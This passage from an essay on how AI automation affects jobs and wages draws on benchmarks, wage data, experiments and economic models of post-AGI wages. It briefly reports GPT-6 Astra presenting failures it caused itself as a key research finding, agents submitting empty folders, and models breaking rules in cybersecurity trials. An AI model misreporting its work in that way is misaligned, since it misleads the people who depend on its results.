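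This fits only half of Vinge's prediction. Highly skilled work grew, but most displaced workers found other, often worse, jobs. Computers were not the only cause. Autor and colleagues find that competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new work in the occupations it affected.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code after learning from vast numbers of examples, can do different tasks from earlier kinds of automation. It can draft a contract without anyone writing down the rules of good legal drafting. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* introduced GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compared the models' results with human work without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you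 do at work*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people across nearly all the sectors tested. None of these models could do physical work such as cleaning an office.

Vinge was right that automation would reach professional work, but wrong about the order in which it would reach different jobs. If many displaced professionals moved into manual and care work, they would push down pay in those jobs.

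Manual work may not stay safe from automation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, can control robots well enough to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, according to an Anthropic statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It can do some robot tasks that nobody explicitly trained it to do.

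Both results are impressive, but a 96% success rate still means one failure in every 25 attempts, and a production line is much more orderly than a hotel room or a patient's home. Robots also spread more slowly than software, because a company can copy a program to a million computers in a day, but someone has to build each robot.

### Why capable AI doesn't replace workers at once

Even for work done on a computer, doing a task well in a test is far from taking over someone's job. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by trying to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026,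 *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

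An AI that scores 82% may do less than 82% of the job, since the missing items may be the hardest or the most important. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little space to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that can be worse than no report, because the reader has to discover the mistake before it does harm.

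The result is less damning than it sounds. Epoch removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. If Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that AI fails. And 11 tasks from one research organization are weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as processing insurance claims.

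Unreliability probably slows replacement more than anything else does. In November UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* described ShellBench, a test of chores involving emails, calendars and bills. Researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and the best agent succeeded all three times on fewer than half the tasks. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts gets three in a row right only 51% of the time.

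Unreliable AI can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI's version takes 15 minutes. If the AI gets a third of the tasks wrong and the person has to redo those, the average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 35. If the AI gets only 5% wrong, the average falls to 18 minutes, but the company still needs someone to check the work. Once errors become rare enough for the company to stop checking, human time drops to zero. AI can therefore help people with a task for years and then replace them quite suddenly.

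Tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down, is another obstacle. An experienced assistant knows which client hates phone calls and which figures in the old spreadsheet nobody trusts. GDPval supplied the necessary context with each task, but according to Transformer, models still seemed weaker in occupations that depend on relationships or on working out what a client really wants.

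Tests are much harder when AI has to find the context itself. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. The facts for one finance task, a mock deal to buy most of a snack company, are scattered across about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work in the initial results. Every model scored zero in law. GDPx is also harder than GDPval in other ways, and safety filters lowered some scores, so missing context explains only part of the difference.

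Work outside tests may be messier still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI to argue that benchmarks, which favor tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, overstate the length of the tasks AI can handle. He finds that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had predicted.

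AI is improving on messy work too. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, and counts a project as a success only if the result is as good as a paid professional's. In the first results, from 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the test, found that 46% of the failures were below professional quality and 36% were incomplete or unusable. Some agents handed in truncated videos or empty folders. The newest models automate substantially more, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

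Cost slows automation less. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, puts the average cost of a GDPx task at about $51 for Opus 5.5 and $16 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 10.9%. Each success therefore cost about $428 with Opus and $149 with Gemini. That may be cheap compared with a day of a lawyer's or chip designer's time, but someone also has to find the one success among eight or nine finished tasks. Cost is a bigger obstacle for simpler work, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the most expensive models already cost too much to use for many tasks.

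But in September, Epoch AI estimated that the price of having AI do a task was falling 13-fold a year, which would turn a $51 task into one of about $4 within a year. It also found that the computers now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

The cost of legal responsibility is harder to reduce. An engineer who signs off the plans for a bridge gives the client a calculation and takes legal responsibility for it. A company that replaces the engineer with AI takes on that responsibility itself, so it will want to know that the AI follows instructions. But in GDPx, models broke at least one of the rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. In some professions, the law also requires a licensed person, however good the software is.

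### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor include these sources of delay in a general forecast about AI. They argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, and not as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be important. Electricity transformed nearly every industry, but it took decades, and people stayed in control of it.

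Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use the products, and organizations, laws and norms change to make the most of them. Laboratory progress speeds up only the beginning of this sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through safety-critical work decades after it becomes technically capable of doing it, and they consider benchmark scores a poor guide to economic effects.

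One of Narayanan's examples is the electrification of factories. Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. A law firm that uses AI to draft faster but still sends every draft through the same chain of people may be at a similar early stage.

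The need for real-world experience could also limit how fast AI itself improves. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra summarizes this argument using the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Such systems have to fail in the real world to learn from their failures. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and many people don't want to be test subjects.

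If the thesis is right, the transition could be slow enough for workers to adjust, much as farm families did over seventy years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, by specifying what it should do and checking that it does it. This is the kind of new task that Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory allows for. It could also be Hanson's plateau, because if lawyers, accountants and engineers all end up supervising AI and AI then becomes good at that too, they could lose that work at about the same time.

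Critics have often objected to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word is an odd fit because Narayanan, in an interview, seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The complaint about the label is fair, but the timing of such changes matters more for workers.

In the LessWrong essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about timing, and thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But oliviahelens rejects their inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still end up unlike any before it. This seems right, and the ten-task example follows the same pattern: automation is helpful for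 nine stages and eliminates the job at the tenth.

A more direct objection to the slow timetable is that AI may need less reorganization than electricity did. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, but an AI system can do some of the reorganizing itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records. A system that could read the files, ask colleagues questions and learn the job as a new employee does would fit into the company as it is. People have already begun to use AI this way for small tasks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed adults in which one in five American workers said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

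How readily an organization can hand a task to AI depends on the task. Epoch began to hand its basic charts to AI as soon as a model could usually make a good one, without redesigning the organization or waiting for a change in the law. But Epoch loses only a few minutes when a chart is bad. A hospital that hands its prescriptions to AI needs far better evidence that the AI will be right, and has to settle who is responsible when it isn't.

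## Whether valuable work is concentrating in a small elite

Companies hand work to AI one task at a time, so most workers keep part of their job for a while, and that part can become more or less valuable. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected "truly productive" work to be done by a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". The word "productive" is too vague to test, but one testable reading is that a shrinking share of workers accounts for a growing share of labor's contribution to output.

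Nobody can observe each worker's contribution directly, so economists look at pay. The best single measure is the share of all wages that goes to the top 1% or 0.1% of earners. The pay gap between more and less skilled workers is also relevant, as is the pay of scarce specialists such as leading AI researchers.

Pay is an imperfect guide to the value of someone's work because it also depends on bargaining power, luck and, at the very top, the stock market. According to Inequality.org's *Income Inequality*, top earners' wages fell in 2022 because the figures include income from stock options.

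Wage data also leave out everyone without a wage. Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each, and machines then replace 50 of them while the other 50 keep their pay. Half the people now do all the work, much as Vinge predicted, but the wage data show perfect equality because the remaining workers all earn the same. Top wage shares therefore mean little unless employment holds up. By late 2026 it mostly had, apart from weaker hiring of young workers in some jobs.

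### Why a few people might do more of the valuable work

The most familiar explanation is skill-biased technical change, in which new technology raises demand for skilled workers and lowers it for others. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, explains the history through what he calls mass expertise. As Quartz recounts, industrial growth created jobs for typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators, who had to read, write and calculate but mostly followed rules. When computers took over such work, the need for mass expertise ended and professionals with degrees benefited.

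The strongest evidence for such a concentration is that the real wages of Americans without a college education fell after 1980 even though these workers were becoming scarcer relative to graduates, as *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) shows. Scarcity normally raises wages, so demand for these workers must have fallen faster than their supply. Computers may not be the only reason, because imports and weaker unions could have had the same effect. College graduates are also more than a third of American adults, far too many to be the small elite Vinge predicted.

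In his 1981 superstar model, the economist Sherwin Rosen showed that slightly better performers can earn vastly more once one person can serve a whole market. The winners could therefore be a much smaller group.

Imagine 1,000 singers who each perform in their own town for 1,000 listeners. People would pay $10 to hear the best singer and $9 to hear any of the others, so the best earns $10,000 a night and the rest earn $9,000. Then recordings arrive, and copies cost nothing. The other singers can cut their prices almost to zero, but the best can still charge nearly $1 more, because the recording is worth $1 more to each listener. The best singer sells to all million people and earns almost $1 million, while the other 999 earn almost nothing, though they are as talented as before. In reality listeners have different tastes, so more than one singer makes a living, but the effect on pay is similar.

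AI researchers are in much the same position as the best singer, since a company can use one improvement in every copy of its model. If a company expects to sell $20 billion of AI services a year, a researcher who raises sales by half a percent is worth $100 million a year to it. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. That averages about $62.5 million a year, more than 500 times the median salary of $118,000 that Payscale (2026), a company that sells pay data, gives for an AI analyst. But an offer like this also reflects a bidding war, and a few such offers don't show that valuable work is concentrating across the economy.

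A person whose skill is copied by a machine doesn't always get rich from it. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, has a network of more than 100,000 freelancers, including doctors and winemakers, who help train models. The freelancers are paid for their time, while the developers sell the models that copy their skills. Mercor's chief executive calls this a new category of work. NDTV Profit reports that Daron Acemoglu replied on the CBS program 60 Minutes that few people have such jobs compared with the number AI will replace.

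AI agents could also concentrate work by letting one expert do the work of a team. Suppose 100 analysts each write one report a week, and agents then let each write ten. If clients want three times as many reports, 30 analysts are enough.

Employers will want to keep the analysts with the best judgment, because each analyst now reviews ten times as much work. Suppose a good analyst misses a serious error in 5% of reports, an average one misses it in 10%, and each missed error costs a client $5,000. The good analyst then saves clients about $250 a week more than the average one if each reviews one report a week, and $2,500 more if each reviews ten. The best 30 analysts could therefore become much better paid while the other 70 look for work elsewhere.

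This example illustrates Vinge's prediction on a small scale, but it assumes that the agents need an expert to catch their mistakes. If they learn to catch their own, the difference between the two analysts disappears, and the company has little reason to employ either.

### When automation makes a job more exclusive

Computers took over routine tasks in many occupations, but pay rose in some and fell in others. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to the tasks left for people to do.

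Autor and Thompson's 2024 lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* defines expertise as the ability to do a particular task. Expertise in this sense earns a premium only if few people have it. The lecture compares air traffic controllers, whose median earnings are $137,380 a year, with school crossing guards, who earn $36,370. Both prevent collisions, but almost anyone could quickly learn to be a crossing guard.

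The model's two main assumptions are that people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that each worker in a job must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do. If machines take over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Their pay rises, but fewer people qualify. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify for the job, and its pay falls.

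Computers took over the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks, which left them with problems that require training. But for inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part of the job, such as computing prices, and left the counting and stocking.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
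| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks fit Vinge's pattern of fewer and better-paid workers, while inventory clerks became more numerous and lower paid. Multiplying the number of workers by their hourly pay gives a rough total for each group. The total fell from about $21 million an hour to $20 million for accounting clerks and rose from about $8 million to $18 million for inventory clerks. So between these two occupations, labor income shifted toward the one requiring less expertise.

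To check whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that rare, field-specific words usually indicate specialized knowledge. Across 303 occupations, wages rose and employment fell where the remaining work required more expertise than before, and the reverse happened where it required less.

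The wage result is more convincing than the explanation for employment. Autor and Thompson think the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people were qualified. But the cause may have been ordinary displacement. They acknowledge that customers may have wanted only so much bookkeeping, so fewer clerks were needed as each became more productive.

The formal version of the model comes close to Vinge's prediction. Workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and machines can do every expert task up to some level, which rises over time. When that level reaches 0.5, half of all workers still have expertise that employers will pay extra for, and at 0.9 only a tenth do. The others move into jobs that anyone can do, which all pay the same.

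But nobody in the model becomes unemployed, because Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, that machines never take over. The model therefore shows how an elite could shrink without technological unemployment. If machines also learned the generic tasks, the people outside the elite would have no work to move into. Autor and Thompson consider that possibility in a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), whose scenarios range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor.

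Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could let many more people do work that now requires elite experts. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool might handle cases that once needed a doctor. This would be the opposite of Vinge's prediction. But as the inventory clerks illustrate, opening a job to more people raises the pay of those who enter it from worse jobs and lowers the pay of those already in it. If the tool becomes good enough that anyone can use it, the nurse's extra pay disappears too.

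### Who gained in experiments

Most early experiments with generative AI found that it helped the weakest workers most. The best known is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats with customers. It did so in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

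Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse service. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a gain of 35% for the bottom fifth of agents by skill and no gain for the top fifth.

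Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar result for writing. They gave 453 college-educated professionals tasks such as drafting a press release, and let a randomly chosen half use the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Weak writers improved more than strong ones, which narrowed the gap in quality.

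*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern in job applications. An AI tool helped people tailor cover letters to the job, but people whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average got less than half the average benefit.

The tools narrowed the gap between the best workers and the rest. This seems to contradict Vinge, but it would also happen if the AI did more of the work. Suppose three agents resolve two, three and four problems an hour, and anyone who follows the AI's suggestions can resolve at least three. The first agent improves by 50%, the other two don't improve at all, and the results become more equal. But the first agent's own skill no longer affects the result, and only the third agent adds anything beyond what the AI supplies to everybody. If the AI improves until anyone who follows it can resolve five problems an hour, all three agents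 become equally productive regardless of their own skill at solving problems.

So results can become more equal even as what people themselves contribute becomes more concentrated. It is unclear how far this happened in customer support, because the company still needed someone to talk to the customer, and agents also seem to have learned from the tool. Those who followed its suggestions more often learned faster, even when the tool was unavailable, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

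Differences in how much people use a tool also make the evidence harder to interpret. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divided customer-service agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. The lowest-rated fifth used the AI tool 39.3% of the time and the highest-rated fifth 18.3%. Even if using the tool helped everyone by the same amount, giving people access to it would help the lowest-rated group about twice as much. The highest-rated agents may have ignored advice they didn't need or passed up help they could have used.

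Stronger workers gain more than weaker ones when AI takes the easy work and leaves the hard cases. *AI and jobs* describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without help from a custom-built chatbot. The chatbot spoke to customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. Highly skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster, and said they felt more motivated. Less skilled agents slowed down because nearly every customer who reached them was now difficult, and they reported stress and lower morale. This resembles what happened to accounting clerks, except that the weaker agents were still in the job.

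Ability also matters when people have to notice that the AI is wrong. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for tasks it did well and tasks it did badly. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that more capable consultants benefited more on the tasks GPT-4 did badly, and that people who trusted it on those tasks did worse.

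Great expertise doesn't guarantee a gain, either. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers working on software they already knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Later models can complete tasks that would take a programmer a day, so the trial is poor evidence about programmers in late 2026. But it does show that the gains to experts depend heavily on how good the AI is.

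None of these experiments measured what one expert can do with a team of agents, which is the case that matters most for Vinge's prediction. An assistant that suggests the next sentence helps people who don't know what to write, but an agent that works alone for hours needs someone to choose the task and judge the result, and experts are probably better at both. The Anthropic staff who thought AI had made them twelve times as productive were highly skilled people doing this kind of work, though they were estimating their own gains.

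### What American wages show

The rise of top pay in the United States seems at first to be good evidence for Vinge's prediction. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculates from Social Security records that real wages grew by 182% for the top 1% of earners between 1979 and 2023, and by 44% for the bottom 90%. The top 1% received 7.3% of all wages in 1979 and 12.4% in 2023.

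Pay also became more concentrated within the top 1%. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that the top 0.1% earned 1.6% of all wages in 1979 and 4.4% in 2023. Their share of the top 1%'s wages rose from about 22% to about 35%.

But nearly all of the increase in the top 1%'s share of wages came before 2000. The share was 13.8% in 2000, 14.1% in 2007 and 13.8% in 2020, according to the Economic Policy Institute (2021). It has had no clear upward trend since 2000, although computers became far more powerful. If better computers steadily concentrated valuable work, the share should have kept rising. We can also learn little about AI's effect so far from the records, because they stop in 2023, before companies used agents widely.

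Further down the wage scale, the rise in inequality has partly reversed. The Economic Policy Institute tracks real hourly wages at the 10th percentile (the wage that a tenth of workers earn less than), the median, and the 90th percentile. Its figures show very different patterns before and after 2014.

| Real hourly wage | Growth, 1979–2014 | Growth, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1% | 30% |
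| Median | 11% | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 37% | 20% |

The lowest-paid workers gained nothing over 35 years, but since then they have gained more than any other group in the table. Workers in the middle gained least in the second period, so they did not catch up with the top even as inequality at the bottom fell. The figures come from a household survey, which can't measure the very highest wages accurately.

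Better technology probably isn't the main reason for the wage gains at the bottom. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, an interview with Persuasion, Autor credits higher state minimum wages before the pandemic and a shortage of workers afterwards. He adds that income kept concentrating at the top throughout. Garcia and Glasner (2026), in *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, likewise link broad wage growth to long periods of low unemployment. These gains could fade if AI or an ordinary recession made workers less scarce.

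The compression may have stalled. Growth at the 10th percentile stopped in 2025, and the incomes of the poorest fifth of households rose 1.5% that year after inflation, compared with 2.1% for all households (Equitable Growth, 2026). But in August 2026, after-tax wages were up 4.7% from a year earlier for lower-income households and 3.5% for higher-income ones, without adjusting for inflation, according to *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (CBS News). An economist quoted there partly blames AI for weak job growth in fields such as finance and technology.

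If AI mainly reduces demand for office workers, it could narrow the gap between them and manual workers for a time. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of Apollo found that after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones (as reported in *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs*, Black Enterprise, 2026). But only 11 of the 321 occupations they studied counted as highly exposed, and Acemoglu told CNBC that he saw no convincing evidence yet of meaningful effects on wages.

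Payscale's data for the second quarter of 2026 also suggest that the scarce workers aren't all intellectuals. Pay rose fastest for ironworker foremen and equipment maintenance technicians, by 18% each, and then for logistics supervisors, by 15%. Payscale also found that pay for a small group of AI specialists was rising faster than pay for other office workers. Some of the demand for electricians, ironworkers and other tradespeople comes from building data centers for AI, and could fall when construction slows.

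### Acemoglu's list of who would keep work

In October 2026 Acemoglu told the German magazine Der Spiegel that the labor market would cease to exist if AI came anywhere near a superintelligence that did everything better than any person. In the Spanish translation by RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, he said there would be room only for craftspeople, specialized engineers or entrepreneurs. Tatar-inform's Russian report, *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ*, lists manual workers instead of craftspeople. Either could be a translation of the German word *Handwerker*, which covers trades such as plumbing and carpentry.

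Acemoglu and Vinge both imagine a future in which most people have lost their place in the economy. In Vinge's version, automation takes over progressively higher-level work and leaves only an elite at the top, while Acemoglu's list includes people who work with their hands. The United States alone has millions of plumbers, electricians and carpenters, too many to be an elite. Acemoglu's version better fits the uneven abilities of current AI.

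The list is harder to defend if machines do everything better than people. Specialized engineers would have no obvious protection, and craftspeople would depend on robots staying scarce or expensive. Entrepreneurs might do well mainly because they own the machines, so their income would be more a return on capital than payment for work.

Acemoglu was also describing what would follow from near-superintelligence, which he doesn't think exists yet. He said the threat would come within the next ten years, not today or tomorrow. A month earlier he had said that AI was still far from superhuman. elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía* cites his estimate that companies could profitably automate about 5% of current tasks over the next decade. On 60 Minutes, his worst case was that American unemployment would triple in a decade. That would be a disaster, but nearly nine in ten people in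 the labor force would still have jobs.

He doesn't think even that is inevitable. In a 2026 paper with Autor and Simon Johnson, he argues that companies could design AI to extend workers' expertise and create new tasks for them, and that taxes and other policies could encourage this. He admitted to Der Spiegel that the idea conflicts with the AI industry's financial interests.

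## What wages would be if machines could do all work

Comparative advantage could leave people some work even if machines did everything better, contrary to Acemoglu's warning that the labor market would cease to exist.

Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or clean four rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. Each room cleaned means five fewer reports from the machine, but only one fewer from the person. If reports sell for $1 each, the machine's owner will use it for cleaning only if a room brings in at least $5. A person can charge slightly less than that and get the job, even though the machine cleans four times as fast.

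Now suppose owners build so many machines that the price of a report falls to 10 cents. Machines will clean a room for 50 cents, so nobody can charge more. People still earn more by cleaning than by writing reports, as the principle predicts, but only 50 cents an hour. They can live on that only if food and rent have become very cheap too.

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett points out that comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but not that either gains much, so it is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* says this already happens, since about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet even though they could all gain from trade.

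### What happened to horses

Horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, but tractors displaced most of the horses on American farms. A horse's work still had value, but often less than the cost of its feed and stable. The blog post *What about the horses* calls the example of horses one of the most common objections to the claim that human labor would still have value after AGI.

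A reader of *What about the horses* argued that AI workers resemble engines because companies can mass-produce them. Raising and educating a new worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. But people alive today only have to earn enough to live on from now on, not enough to earn back the cost of their upbringing.

People can also learn new kinds of work, and technology can make them more productive. In a toy model in the discussion of *Learning more from horse employment history*, everyone stays employed at a living wage if technology that helps workers improves fast enough. If it improves by only 1% or 2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more, human labor eventually becomes obsolete. Horses were probably in the second situation, since little seems to have made them more productive between 1910 and 1960.

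Horses kept some jobs because people enjoy riding and racing them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people may also want human entertainers and companions, but no law of economics ensures that there will be enough of these jobs or that they will pay well. The analogy is a weaker guide to living standards, because people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them and vote for public pensions.

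### Restrepo's answer

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the standard account of automation with Acemoglu, works out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) where wages would settle after AGI. The model has two premises:

1. For every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of compute can replace an hour of human labor.
2. The total amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

The first premise allows that replacing people could take a great deal of compute. Restrepo counts the energy that machines need for physical work as part of compute, and assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. For example, a program as good as the best therapists in the world, available at any hour, might need too much compute to be practical, but he doubts that people who had it would insist on a human therapist.

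The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / α

where *L* is the human labor spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it and α is the compute that replaces one unit of labor.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or its price rises without limit. He suggests energy production, food, science and national security as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without the work becoming extremely expensive. It might include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

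Compute is eventually used for all the bottleneck work, even if people at first specialize in some of it according to comparative advantage. The number of people is limited, so the work they specialize in would become ever more expensive, until it was worth using compute for that too. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a very large country trading with a small one may make both goods and set their prices.

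Before this point, compute and labor multiply each other. If output is the square root of compute times labor, quadrupling compute doubles both output and wages. Afterwards they only add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is all the compute in the economy, *H* is the compute that would replace every worker, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. Extra compute raises output but no longer makes a worker more productive. If a worker's job would take α units of compute, the worker earns the value of that compute, *A* × α. Workers who can do several tasks choose the one that saves the most compute.

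For example, suppose 100 people work, replacing each of them takes 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5 of output an hour. No employer will pay a worker more than $50 an hour, since 10 units of compute do the same work for $50. Competition among employers keeps the wage from falling below that. If the economy has 1,000 units of compute, compute and labor each earn $5,000 an hour, and the labor share is 50%. If compute then grows a hundredfold, it earns $500,000 an hour, while each worker still earns $50. Output is about 50 times as high, and the labor share falls to about 1%.

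Better software doesn't necessarily lower this wage. If programmers halve the compute needed for every kind of work, replacing a worker takes 5 units instead of 10, but each unit produces $10 instead of $5, so the wage is still $50. If they halve it only for plumbing, plumbers' pay falls to roughly $25 unless they can switch to other work.

Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but it pays them less than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If it paid more, employers would use compute instead.

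Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to, total output couldn't rise, because markets in the model already put everyone where they produce most. The workers must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. The result applies to workers' total earnings, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It also requires that people in the zone can get the land and energy they need, even if machines could use those resources more profitably.

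The labor share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can do about 10^21 calculations a second, while a human brain can do 10^16 to 10^18. The computers therefore match only 1,000 to 100,000 people, and their capacity would have to double 23 to 30 times before eight billion people supplied just 1% of the combined computing capacity of people and computers. But the brain's capacity may be a poor guide to how much compute a job takes. The estimate that OpenAI's daily text output could match the work of 20 million researchers implies that some jobs need far less compute than a brain provides.

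### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian respond to Restrepo's paper and doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that uses no compute, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose those gains.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how much workers could lose. In its model, machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can produce. The table applies the paper's equations to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Wages and output both start at 1.

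| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 75% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 53% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation uses plentiful capital and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, workers crowd into so few tasks that their wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. This final wage equals the wage they earned when machines could do nothing, so Restrepo's theorem holds, but it is less than a quarter of the peak wage.

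The United States may still be on the rising part of this curve. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average American wages even as the labor share falls. Wages could still collapse later. With the values Korinek and Suh chose to match a labor share of 66%, the wage starts at about 1.4 and would fall by nearly two thirds, to 0.5, under full automation.

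The table holds capital fixed, but people respond to automation by investing more, which makes labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by about 2% a year in the long run. Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of about 9% a year, when wages grow by 18% a year. Beyond that rate, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows, and if automation exceeds 18% a year, wages collapse.

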